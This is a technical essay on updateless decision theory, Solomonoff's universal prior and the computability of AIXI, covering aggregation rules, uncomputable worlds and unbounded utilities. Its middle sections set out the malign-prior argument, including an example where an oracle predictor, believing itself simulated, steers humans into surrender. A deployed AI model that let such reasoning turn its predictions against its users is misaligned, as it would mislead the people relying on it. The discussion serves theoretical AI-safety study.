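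An agent could avoid putting weights on machines by ranking each policy by its lowest prior value on any machine. With machines 1 and 2, this agent refuses, giving up an advantage of 8,400 on one machine to avoid a loss of less than 1 on the other. An updateless agent would keep to a plan chosen this way, but it might disagree with its updating counterpart even in problems without predictors, as in Hanany and Klibanoff's urn problem.

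If we include every universal machine, the rule gives every policy the same score. For any world, some universal machine gives that world nearly all the weight, so a policy's lowest value is in effect its utility in its worst world. Some computable world yields the minimum utility whatever the agent does, so every policy's score is that minimum.

The agent could instead minimise its largest shortfall from the best policy on any machine. If T and R were the only worlds, it would pay, because paying falls short by at most $100 and refusing can fall short by $10,000. But program lengths no longer affect the comparison, so a world that takes a billion bits to describe counts as much as a simple one. With every computable world included and utilities bounded, all deterministic policies tie again. For each policy, some world gives it the minimum utility and gives the maximum to any policy that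 acts differently after one particular history.

*Geometric UDT* proposes a bargain that lies between averaging and protecting the worst case. It divides the prior into hypotheses, takes the updating agent's policy as the fallback, and chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. Demski had earlier illustrated the idea with an agent that has $500 and an Omega that asks for $100 five times, all based on one coin toss. If the agent pays n times, it ends with 500 − 100n dollars in the losing world and 500 + 10,000n in the winning one. The product of these amounts is 6.15 million at n = 2, 6.10 million at n = 3 and zero at n = 5, so the agent pays twice, whereas one that maximised expected dollars would pay all five times.

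The illustration takes $0 as the fallback in both worlds. If the fallback is instead what an updating agent would do, the losing world keeps its $500 by refusing and can only lose by paying, so no bargain is possible unless it gets something elsewhere in return. The rule would also refuse in the mugging with two machines, because machine 2 gains nothing from paying. A bargain also fails whenever two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, since one can gain only what the other loses. The class of all computable environments with positive and negative rewards contains many such pairs.

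## Worlds the prior leaves out and simulators it lets in

Averaging over machines, guarding against the worst machine and bargaining between hypotheses only change how computable worlds are weighed against each other, so uncomputable worlds still have zero weight. Some computable worlds may contain beings who want to influence the agent.

### Devices that no program can imitate

A halting oracle is a device that can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No program can do this. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi asks what we should think if aliens who had proved trustworthy and benevolent told us they had a halting oracle. Under a universal prior, the probability that they are right is zero, because no computable world contains such a device.

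Weighting worlds by the length of their descriptions in a logic that can define halting would enlarge the class but still leave some worlds out. Matolcsi took his example from Wei Dai, whose own version shows this. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai imagines a prior built on a second-order logic, which can make statements about sets of things as well as individual things. An alien claims to have a device that decides whether any statement in this logic is true. By Tarski's theorem, a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own statements, so the device has no finite description in the logic. The new prior therefore gives the alien's claim zero probability, but we would give it a small positive one. A stronger logic could describe this device, but not a device that decides truth in the stronger logic.

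One commenter replied that such a device is impossible, since someone could ask it about its own answers and produce a contradiction. Dai answered that the device only decides statements in the logic. If the device exists, describing the universe requires a richer language, and the device can't answer every question in that language.

Dai's other argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest integer not definable in a given number of words", a phrase that seems to define the integer in few words. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a discussion on a logic mailing list, Dai (2009) takes any probability distribution P and considers the first object x, in some fixed order, with P(x) < 1/3^^^3. Here 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. Since x has a short description, a prior that favours short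 descriptions should give it a much higher probability than that, but P doesn't, whichever distribution P is.

The obvious objection is that this description of x doesn't let anyone compute x, so Solomonoff's prior wouldn't count it as a description. Dai responded by asking how we could be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Abram Demski, who took part in the 2009 discussion, questioned whether description length should be the only thing that determines probability. Dai then gave a version that doesn't mention description length. Let x_n be the first object with P(x_n) < 1/3^^^n, and define a rival distribution by

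P′(x_n) = 1/3^n, and P′(x) = c · P(x) for every other x

with c chosen so that the total is 1. For n = 2, 3^^^2 is about 7.6 trillion, so P′ gives x_2 a probability of 1/9 and P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion. The ratio is already more than 800 billion, and it grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. Every prior that someone can define therefore fails to dominate some other definable prior. Demski added that some uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so dominance does not single out the universal prior.

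### Whether the omission can hurt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, which doesn't require the universe to be computable. A person who reasons about halting oracles is still carrying out a computation, so the mixture already includes that person's predictions.

Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the universal prior at prediction, but looked for games in which the human could earn more. In one game, a being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can solve uncomputable problems, works out which bit the universal predictor will guess next and then supplies the other bit, so the predictor is always wrong. A player who always guesses 0 is right whenever the predictor guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, so the player's lead grows without limit.

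Yudkowsky objected to counting guesses. If each player instead states a probability for each bit and scores the logarithm of the probability given to the actual bit, dominance limits the universal predictor's loss on every sequence, computable or not. For example, if the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 2^−10, the predictor's total score can never be more than 10 bits below that of a player who always states one half. Yudkowsky expected the predictor's probabilities in Dai's game to approach one half, so that it would keep guessing wrongly but by ever smaller margins.

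Dai conceded this, provided that the rival's probabilities are computable. But a person can reason about quantities that no program can compute. The busy beaver number BB(n) is roughly the longest that a halting Turing machine with n states can run. Someone who believes the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and can win BB(101) by betting on it, can tell that the bet is good without being able to compute either number.

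Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, and Dai described a sequence made of BB(1) ones, then a zero, then BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0. A person who knows how the sequence was made always bets on 1, because the next zero is too far away to be worth waiting for. The universal predictor gives a probability above 2^−100 to a zero at any position with a short description, such as twice as far along as the previous zero. It therefore makes some bad bets after every zero, and its total loss grows without limit.

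In this example, an agent using the universal prior can lose to a computable player in an uncomputable world, but it loses only 2^−100 on each bad bet. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights of all the rounds sum to 10, so the total loss is below 10^−29. Dai's objection is strongest for an agent that values the distant future as much as the present, or one that can win amounts like BB(101).

### Zero weight in a fixed policy

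A policy must prescribe something after every history, including one in which aliens demonstrate their oracle. Since the oracle's world has no weight, the prescription depends entirely on computable worlds that produce the same history, and some always exist. For example, about a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, and a world program can correctly determine which of them halt if it stores the number that do. It runs them all until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Storing this number takes 20 bits, and covering programs one bit longer takes one more.

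An updateless agent may therefore use the aliens' device much as we would. After a long run of correct answers, its policy can be to trust the next one, because worlds where the device keeps working make up part of the remaining weight. For Dai's truth device, storing the answers may take about one bit per question, so worlds that store them lose weight much faster.

Zero weight is a bigger problem when one branch depends on another. In the mugging decided by program lengths, each extra bit in the rewarding world's program doubles the reward that Omega must offer. If that world contains a device that answers the 20-bit questions, the reward must be about a million times larger. If it needs a true oracle, no finite reward is enough. A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* suspected that priors with and without oracles would lead to nearly the same posterior probabilities after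 our observations. Even if that is right, it doesn't help an updateless agent here, because the agent chooses its policy using the prior.

Another commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggested that if someone built such a device, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. That amounts to replacing the prior after seeing the device. The open-minded agents that Macé and colleagues describe could do this, but a strictly updateless agent could not.

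### Rewards that outgrow the weights

The prior value is a sum over infinitely many worlds, and if utilities can be arbitrarily large, the sum may not exist. Suppose that world n gives 2^n units of utility to any policy that performs some ritual. Its program needs a fixed text of c bits plus a description of n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so its weight is about 2^−c/n². The contribution of world n to the prior value, in units of 2^−c, is

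2^n / n²

which is about 10 for n = 10, 2,600 for n = 20 and 1.2 million for n = 30. The sum is infinite, so the ritual looks better than any policy with a finite value. If other worlds punish the ritual by similar amounts, positive and negative terms both grow without limit, and the total depends on the order in which we add them.

Peter de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that the difficulty is general. He models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has seen finitely many input-output pairs and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits them. These probabilities need not be computable, but they must stay above some positive computable function. De Blanc proved that if the absolute value of the utility grows at least as fast as some unbounded computable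 function of the output, the expected utility of every input is undefined. A computable utility function therefore gives well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded.

This happens because the largest output of an n-bit program grows faster than any computable function of n, as busy beaver numbers do. The probabilities can't shrink that fast, because a computable function bounds them from below. The products of probability and utility therefore don't shrink toward zero, and their sum doesn't converge. Observations don't fix this, since any finite set of them leaves infinitely many such functions in the class.

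De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009) extends the result to repeated interaction, where the agent evaluates policies. Under certain assumptions, one of which he thought might be implausible, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined, so an updateless agent cannot use it to rank policies.

A bound on utility removes the problem. If we cap the rewards in the ritual example at 1,000 units, the terms soon become 1,000/n², and the whole sum is about 126. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, worlds whose weights total δ can change the difference in expected utility between two policies by at most δ. If a policy gains 0.01 in a world of weight 2^−10, only worlds with a total weight above about 2^−16.6 can outweigh that gain. The discounted rewards in Leike's version of AIXI satisfy such a bound. The bound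 also rules out Dai's bet on BB(101). But it has to match what the agent values, and it misrepresents the preferences of an agent that would care twice as much about twice as many happy lives at every scale.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Even with bounded utility, a simple world may strongly influence the agent's choices. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that some of the simplest programs that predict our observations may contain beings who try to control the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the argument in more detail. "Malign" here means that the prior's predictions serve these beings' ends rather than its user's.

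Xu imagines using the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. It may be shorter than the first because the universe's starting conditions are simpler than the room's. A third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. This program may be the shortest, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise it for its running time, although a prior that did would give it less weight.

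According to this argument, a short program can specify a universe with simple laws in which life evolves and some inhabitants have goals. Inhabitants who work out that their laws are simple will know that their universe contributes to the universal prior. The program must read its output from somewhere, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, and the inhabitants can look for the places that a short program would read. They then make those places match the observations of someone in another universe who uses the prior. As long as every prediction is correct, their program keeps its weight. When that person faces an important decision, the inhabitants change the predictions to get the decision they want.

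If an honest program and the simulators' program have both predicted every observation so far, and the simulators' program is 10 bits shorter, the next prediction follows the simulators with a probability of 99.9%, no matter how many observations there have been.

#### How short the simulators' program could be

Xu estimated the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In a language well suited to it, the rule takes about 4 bytes. Xu allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output, then gave a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu guessed that specifying observations that show someone making an important decision with a particular universal prior would take at least a million bytes.

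These figures are guesses. Xu claimed no expertise on the starting pattern, and nobody has shown that 8 bytes could produce intelligent life. Xu also used the reference machine on which the Game of Life has the shortest program, arguing that the simulators can concentrate on users whose reference machine favours them.

This freedom to concentrate is called the anthropic update. An honest program must pick out the sequence that the user is watching. The simulators can ignore every sequence except those that someone feeds into the prior for an important decision, since only those are worth predicting. Xu guessed that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. These guesses would give the simulators a billionfold to trillionfold advantage, or about 30 to 40 bits. *Some problems with making induction benign,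 and approaches to them* explains that Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own. It warns that a version that could might remove the simulators' advantage but would still be open to what the post calls simulation warfare.

#### Objections

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malign must be longer than one that stays honest, since it must also specify the switch. Xu replies that the inhabitants of the simulated universe decide to switch, so the program needs no extra bits to specify it. This is a good answer if such inhabitants exist and their universe is simple, but nobody has established this.

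Another objection is that the simulators may not control the simplest places to read from. In the Game of Life, for example, a program might read a cell from the very first step, long before anyone has evolved. Xu reports Christiano's answer that an honest program has the same problem, because it must also find the right place and time to start reading. Simulating other universes may also take more resources than the influence is worth. Xu thinks this depends on how much computing power the simulators have, and that the same work could give them influence in many universes that use the prior.

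Different simulators presumably want different things, so their influence might also cancel. But Xu expects one simple universe to dominate any given version of the prior, because weights fall off quickly with length. And if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability and expect to control 1% of the decisions.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. The universal prior is uncomputable, but the simulators are part of a computation, so they can't calculate what it predicts. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control its user takes less computing power than using it. One reply to the post is that such differences in required power are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. The reply is plausible if the user relies on a computable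 approximation. It is less convincing for an ideal agent that uses the exact prior, although the simulators might need only a rough idea of what that agent would do.

### When copies outnumber originals

The malign prior argument may not need very simple universes. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes an example of Dai's in which two universes, Predictoria and Adversaria, have the same laws of physics. Someone in Predictoria uses the universal prior. The inhabitants of Adversaria have colonised their universe and build a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, each with hidden machines that can influence crucial events. Each copy should have roughly the same weight as the original, so together the copies outweigh it by about a trillion to one, or 40 bits, even though Adversaria is no simpler than Predictoria.

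Matolcsi made a similar argument in 2024, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. When he returned to it in 2026, he noted that a species passes through the thousand years that decide its future only once, and that living minds use a tiny fraction of the universe's energy in that period, while a mature civilisation could use a large fraction. Even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that some civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds that believe they are living through that period, Matolcsi holds that the simulated minds would vastly outweigh the originals.

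A rough calculation supports him if simulated minds need as much energy as living ones. Eight billion people use about 8 × 10^11 watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26. If the Sun shines for 10 billion years, the people of one such millennium use about 2 × 10^−22 of its energy. A billionth of a billionth, or 10^−18, is about 5,000 times as much. The comparison favors the original people because it assumes every star has a population like ours.

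The 2024 post shows how this could corrupt a prediction. Humans deciding whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its unjust demands consult an oracle, an honest and extremely capable predicting machine. They ask it how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute to run, whose makers will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will win approval, and the humans outside the simulation give in and lose their territory.

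### An agent that does not first ask where it is

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability instead of an expected value. A decision outside the simulations affects much of a universe, but the same decision in a simulation that uses little compute affects very little. Suppose the original world and the simulators' world have equal weight, the simulators' world contains a million copies of the decision, and no other world matters. Fighting gains a billion units in the original, and giving in gains one unit in each copy. An agent that first estimates where it is finds that it is almost certainly in a simulation, where giving in is better. An agent that adds up the consequences in both worlds compares a billion units from fighting with a million from giving in, so it fights.

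An updateless agent adds up consequences in this way without any adjustment. Its policy gives the same answer in the original and in the copies, which have seen the same history, and it chooses the policy by

w_O · G > w_S · N · r

where w_O and w_S are the weights of the original and the simulators' world, G is the gain from fighting in the original, N is the number of copies, and r is the gain from giving in for each copy. The agent never needs a probability of being in a simulation. Running more copies moves it only if what happens in them matters by its own values.

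That protection disappears if the agent values only its own rewards, as AIXI does. A simulated reward then counts as much as a real one with the same weight, and the simulators can produce simulated rewards with almost no resources. The agent needs utilities defined over whole worlds, as in Dai's format, and those utilities must distinguish success from a signal of success.

Even with such utilities, the simulators can offer the agent something it wants, such as resources in their own universe. Matolcsi calls this a fair deal and thinks the agent should take such offers into account. Whether it is fair depends on how much weight the prior gives each universe. If the simulators' program is 30 bits shorter than the original world's, one unit of real benefit in their universe outweighs a loss of a billion units in the original. The simulators are like the lizards in Demski's Lizard World in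 this way, except that their universe might produce them without a program that mentions the reward.

Updating would give some protection from simulators, but only once a simulation differs from the original. Until then, an agent sees the same history in both worlds, whether or not it updates. Afterwards, only an updateless agent in the original still gives weight to the simulators' world, so the simulators can keep influencing its choices if they can predict what it would do in histories that their copies never reach.

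A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* pointed out that decision problems usually give the agent a correct model of its world, whereas a real agent must learn which world it is in from its own inductive method. If simulators have distorted that method's predictions, the agent has no undistorted model to fall back on, so it cannot simply decide to ignore them. An updateless agent skips the learning step, but its model is the prior itself, so it can ignore the simulators only if its designer gives their worlds less weight or makes its utility indifferent to them.

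One commenter on Matolcsi's 2024 post raised the related objection that calculating an act's impact still requires a prior over worlds. Matolcsi thought that simulators could distort probabilities calculated from such a prior but not expected values. The commenter considered the prior a choice of values, much like Dai's degrees of concern. If the commenter is right, adding up consequences removes the advantage simulators get from having more copies, but a designer must still decide how much weight to give the simple universes where the simulators live.

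## How hard it is to compute the optimal policy

The worlds in the prior, their weights and the agent's values determine which policies are best, but finding out what those policies do is much harder than specifying the problem. No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. Incomputable problems differ in difficulty, though, and for some a program can still produce answers that improve the longer it runs.

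### Degrees of incomputability

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any accuracy we ask for and then stop. For example, π is computable.

A number is approximable from below if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the true value. The program need not show how close the estimates are. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is an example. Let the number be 1 if the given program stops and 0 if it doesn't. We run that program and report 0 until it stops, then report 1. The report is eventually correct in every case, but no program can always tell whether a report of 0 means that the given program will never stop or only that it hasn't stopped yet.

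A number is limit computable if a program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to it, and the estimates may rise or fall along the way. For example, to estimate whether program p halts and program q doesn't, we can run both and start by guessing no. We change to yes if p halts while q is still running, and back to no if q halts later. The guess changes at most twice, but we can't always tell whether it will change again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit computability as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

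Some questions are harder still, such as whether a program halts on every input. We can test more and more inputs for longer and longer, but no rule for turning the results into guesses settles on the right answer for every program, so the question is not limit computable. Limit computable problems are the hardest that an ordinary computer can approximate, and anything harder requires some form of halting oracle. Leike and Hutter (2015) therefore argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable.

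The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "This program halts" means that there is a step at which it stops, and "this program halts on every input" means that for every input there is such a step. Δ₁ is the computable level and Δ₂ is the limit-computable level. Δ₃ contains whatever a machine with a halting oracle could compute in the limit, and Δ₄ is the next level up.

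### The universal prior

We can approximate Solomonoff's prior M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ(q) whenever a program q finishes printing x.

M is not computable. If it were, a program could generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. M would then give the first 100 bits a weight of at most 2^−100. But if this program contributes a weight of 2^−60 to M, then by dominance M must give those same bits a weight of at least 2^−60, which is a contradiction.

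Prediction uses conditional probabilities, which are ratios such as M(01101)/M(0110). Our estimates of both numbers rise as we find more programs, but the estimated ratio can move either way. Suppose the estimates are 0.01 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.25. A program that prints 01101 adds 0.02 to both, and the ratio rises to 0.5. Programs that print 01100 then add 0.06 to the denominator only, and the ratio falls back to 0.25. The ratio still converges because both estimates do, so conditional probabilities are limit computable.

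Leike gives a short proof by Sterkenburg that M's conditional probabilities are not approximable from below. If they were, a program could extend a string until M gave the next bit at least a one-half probability of being 0, then add a 1, and repeat forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M's probabilities for its actual bits should approach 1. But M would give each of these added 1s a probability of at most one half, and there would be infinitely many of them.

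Solomonoff's rescaled prior, which corrects for the weight lost to programs that stop printing, is also limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare it with a prior that corrects for this loss by counting only programs that print forever. Computing this second prior requires answering a question of the harder kind, whether for every length there is a step at which the program has printed that much. On some universal machines, this prior is not even limit computable.

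### Why ties make exact optimality harder

The results for policies depend on whether we want the best policy or one whose value is within ε of the best after every history. Leike and Hutter prove that policies exist at these levels:

| Policy | Exactly optimal | Within ε after every history |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a known computable environment | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Δ₁ (computable) |
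| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, iterative value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

The two definitions of value differ in how they treat environments that stop. A known environment here never stops. In every row, accepting a near-optimal policy lowers the difficulty by one level, because the agent no longer has to detect ties between acts.

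Suppose a computable environment shows the agent two programs, p and q, and offers a choice between two lottery tickets, P and Q. Ticket P wins 1 unit with probability 1/2 + 2^−(n+1) if p halts at step n, and with probability 1/2 if p never halts. Ticket Q depends on q in the same way. A computer can approximate either probability to any accuracy by running the program for long enough. But to pick the better ticket, it must find out which program halts first, and it will run forever if neither does.

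No algorithm can always pick a best ticket, even though the agent doesn't care which one it gets when they are equally good, so it can't safely give up after a while and pick either one. Suppose algorithm A always picks a best ticket. We can write p and q so that each runs A on this very pair of programs, and then p halts exactly when A picks Q, while q halts exactly when A picks P. The ticket A doesn't pick is then always better, which contradicts the assumption.

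If the agent can accept a loss of 0.004, it only needs to run both programs for six steps. If neither has halted by then, the two probabilities differ by at most 2^−8, so either ticket is acceptable. The exact choice is still limit computable, because the agent can guess P and change to Q if q halts first.

For AIXI, ties cause more trouble because its value estimates come with no error bound. Suppose two acts are both worth exactly 0.6, and their successive estimates are 0.63 and 0.58, then 0.59 and 0.61, then 0.605 and 0.598, and so on. A procedure that always picks the act with the higher estimate may switch between them forever. Either act would be fine, but a limit-computable policy has to settle on one.

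To avoid switching acts forever, the procedure keeps its current act unless another act's estimate is more than δ/2 higher. It then switches to the act with the highest estimate. The estimates converge, so eventually they are all within δ/8 of the true values, and after that the procedure can switch at most once more. The act it settles on is worth at most δ/2 less than the best. The agent may lose this much at every step, so δ must shrink over time. If δ is ε/2 at step 1, ε/4 at step 2 and so on, the total loss stays below ε. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a grid, and they note that the tolerance may shrink at any computable rate.

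This argument requires AIXI's values to be limit computable. The value of an act is a fraction whose numerator is the sum of rewards, weighted by the programs that yield them, and whose denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit the history. If no reward is negative, both can only increase as we find more programs, so the fraction is limit computable for the same reason as a conditional probability. Leike used such near-optimal policies to build a limit-computable version of the exploring agent BayesExp that keeps its weak asymptotic optimality.

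On some universal machines, computing a near-optimal policy for AIXI is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to an environment in which the agent may see a number n and then choose between two acts. The first act gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. After the second, the environment runs the n-th program and gives a reward of 1 at every later step if that program halts, but sends no more percepts if it doesn't. The two acts differ in value by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the best after every history must choose the better act, and its choice shows whether the n-th program halts.

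### Two definitions of value

The recursive value is Leike's value function, which counts each reward when it arrives. The iterative value, Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon, counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter compare them in an environment where one act gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Another act gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises the iterative value chooses the smaller reward.

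The iterative value is also harder to compute. When a program stops, all the rewards it has given drop out of the sum, so the estimate can fall as the horizon grows. No finite amount of checking shows that a program will continue forever. On some universal machines, a near-optimal policy under this definition could be used to decide whether any given program halts on every input. A finite lifetime avoids this extra difficulty because programs only need to last for a fixed number of steps.

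In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) call the recursive value "arguably the correct one" and restate their results in terms of it. They also say that AIXI is not limit computable. But the only lower bound they list for exact AIXI under the recursive value is that it can solve the halting problem on some machines, which a limit-computable policy can also do. Their stronger lower bound applies to the best policy for a specially constructed environment rather than for AIXI's universal mixture.

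The recursive value treats the probability that an environment stops as a probability of death, after which there are no more rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest treating it instead as complete ignorance about what comes next, and judging each policy by the worst rewards that could follow. In one example, a safe act always gives a reward of 1, and a risky act gives 2 but each time has a probability of 1/2 of ending the environment first. If a reward at step t has weight 2^−t, always taking the safe act is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every missing step. This raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, making it the better choice.

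The two readings agree if rewards are nonnegative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst case is then receiving nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under these conditions, the value of a policy the agent can compute can be approximated from below. In general, this fails when rewards can be negative. The result doesn't directly make near-optimal AIXI easier to compute, because the proof for near-optimal policies already works when values are only limit computable.

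### A table that no algorithm can find

An updateless agent ranks policies by prior value, so it doesn't need a policy that is near-optimal after every history. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that follows the best policy for the first 44 steps comes within 0.01 of the best prior value, whatever it does afterwards. If there are two possible percepts at each step, a table of the acts for those steps has 2^44 − 1 entries, or about 17.6 trillion. If there are also only two acts, the table takes up about 2.2 terabytes. Because the table is finite, some program contains it, so the policy is computable. The same reasoning works for any tolerance and any prior, so computable policies come as close as we like to the best prior value.

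Leike and Hutter point out that the optimal policy for a fixed finite lifetime is a finite table, and so is computable. They therefore consider a procedure that must produce the optimal policy for any lifetime it is given.

A program with the right table exists, but we may be unable to find it. Leike and Hutter's proof that no universal machine makes AIXI computable shows why. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program, give no reward while the agent follows the policy, and give a reward of 1 forever once it departs. AIXI's expected reward from following its policy would approach zero. But the environment has some positive weight w, and AIXI's observations never contradict it, so departing is always worth at least w. AIXI would eventually depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

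A similar argument rules out a table-finder, a program that takes any tolerance and prints a table whose prior value is within that tolerance of the best. An environment could run the table-finder with a tolerance far smaller than the environment's own weight, then give zero reward until the agent departs from the table. An agent that follows the table sees only zeros, and the universal mixture learns quickly enough that we can calculate in advance a step by which the agent must expect almost nothing else. Departing from the table by that step would raise the prior value by more than the tolerance, so the table isn't within the tolerance of the best.

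No program can reliably recognise a good table either. If a program accepted only good tables and eventually accepted at least one for every tolerance, we could find a good table for any tolerance by running the program on all tables in parallel until it accepted one.

A program can still settle on a good table after a limited number of revisions. It considers all tables long enough that later rewards are worth less than ε/2, and keeps a lower bound on each table's prior value. The bounds rise as more programs finish, and they never fall, because computing a prior value doesn't involve dividing by the probability of a history. The program switches to the table with the highest bound whenever that bound exceeds the current table's by more than ε/2. If prior values lie between 0 and 1, it switches fewer than 2/ε times, or fewer than 200 times for a tolerance of 0.01, and the last table is within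 ε of the best. However, the program can't tell which switch is the last. The method also works for Dai's world programs, including those with predictors, if a computer can approximate the utility of each world from below.

### Committing to a definition

An updateless agent can commit to following the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. This commitment determines a single policy, even though the agent may be unable to identify it.

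In the mugging decided by program lengths, the agent should pay if T, the world where it loses money, has less than 100 times the weight of R, the world where Omega rewards payers. Suppose the agent has found a 300-bit program for T and a 310-bit program for R. T's weight is then 1,024 times R's, and the agent's best guess is that it should refuse. If it later finds a 304-bit program for R, the ratio falls to about 16, and it should pay. A shorter program for T could reverse the answer again. The agent can approximate both weights from below, so its guess eventually settles unless T's weight is exactly 100 times R's. But when Omega asks for the money, the agent has no general way to tell whether its guess has settled.

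The agent could instead commit to a particular table and look up its action after any history the table covers, but it would have no general way to confirm that the table is close to optimal.

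## What an approximating agent commits itself to

An agent with limited time can only approximate the universal prior. Its stage-n approximation consists of the weights and utilities it has computed after n rounds of running programs. It can freeze, choosing the policy that is best under its stage-n weights and following it from then on. Or it can recompute, following at each later stage the policy that is best under its newest weights. Neither agent conditions on an observation, so both might appear updateless.

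### Freezing and recomputing

In the mugging decided by program lengths, the agent's answer depends on the shortest programs it has found for T, the world where it loses money, and R, the world where Omega rewards payers. Suppose the search goes like this:

| Stage | Shortest program for T | Shortest program for R | Weight of T relative to R | Advantage of paying, in units of R's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
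| 50 | 300 bits | 310 bits | 1,024 | −92,400 |
| 80 | 300 bits | 304 bits | 16 | 8,400 |
| 200 | 295 bits | 304 bits | 512 | −41,200 |

If Omega asks every week about the same toss, an agent that froze at stage 50 always refuses, and one that froze at stage 80 always pays. The recomputing agent refuses, then pays, then refuses again. Unless there is an exact tie, its answer eventually settles, but it may be wrong for many weeks first.

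If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the worlds whose utilities the agent hasn't worked out by stage n have total weight δ, then the policy frozen at that stage has a prior value within δ of the best. This is because the frozen policy is the best one for the other worlds, and the unresolved worlds can add at most δ to the value of any rival. The guarantee is weak because δ does not shrink to zero as n grows. δ includes the weight of programs that run forever without producing anything, and the agent can't recognise all of them.

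Recomputing can change an agent's choice in the same way as updating on a percept, even though a calculation reveals nothing about the outside world. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of π is odd, and if it is even, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the agent can reasonably give each case a probability of one half, which makes paying worth $4,950 more than refusing. If the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd, an agent that froze before the calculation still pays. A recomputing agent refuses, just as an updating agent refuses after seeing a coin land heads.

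Under the exact universal prior, there is no such period of ignorance. A world program that depends on the digit calculates it, and a program in which the digit has a different value needs an extra instruction to change it. Specifying a typical position near the millionth takes about 20 bits, so the altered world gets about a millionth of the weight. Omega would have to offer more than $100 million, not $10,000, to make paying worthwhile. An agent that kept improving its approximation would therefore end up refusing, so its willingness to pay depends on stopping the approximation early.

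### Neth's dilemma

The dilemma in Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies directly to agents that approximate a universal prior. Universal priors converge with one another as data accumulate, but no program can compute them. Computable approximations need not converge with one another. Neth's argument uses a construction Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

A construction like the one used to prove that the universal prior is incomputable applies to any computable probability distribution p over infinite bit strings. A program writes a 0 and then, at each step, writes the bit that p makes less likely. The resulting string D is computable, but p assigns each later bit a probability of at most one half given the bits before it, so p assigns D probability zero.

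A second approximation p′ has its own string D′, and p may give D′ a positive probability while p′ gives it zero. The convergence theorem then does not apply, because it requires the two distributions to agree on which events have positive probability. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that when this agreement fails, at least one of the distributions gives a positive probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as they condition on the same data. The approximations may come from two reference machines or from two ways of approximating the prior on one machine, so finding a natural machine would not solve the problem.

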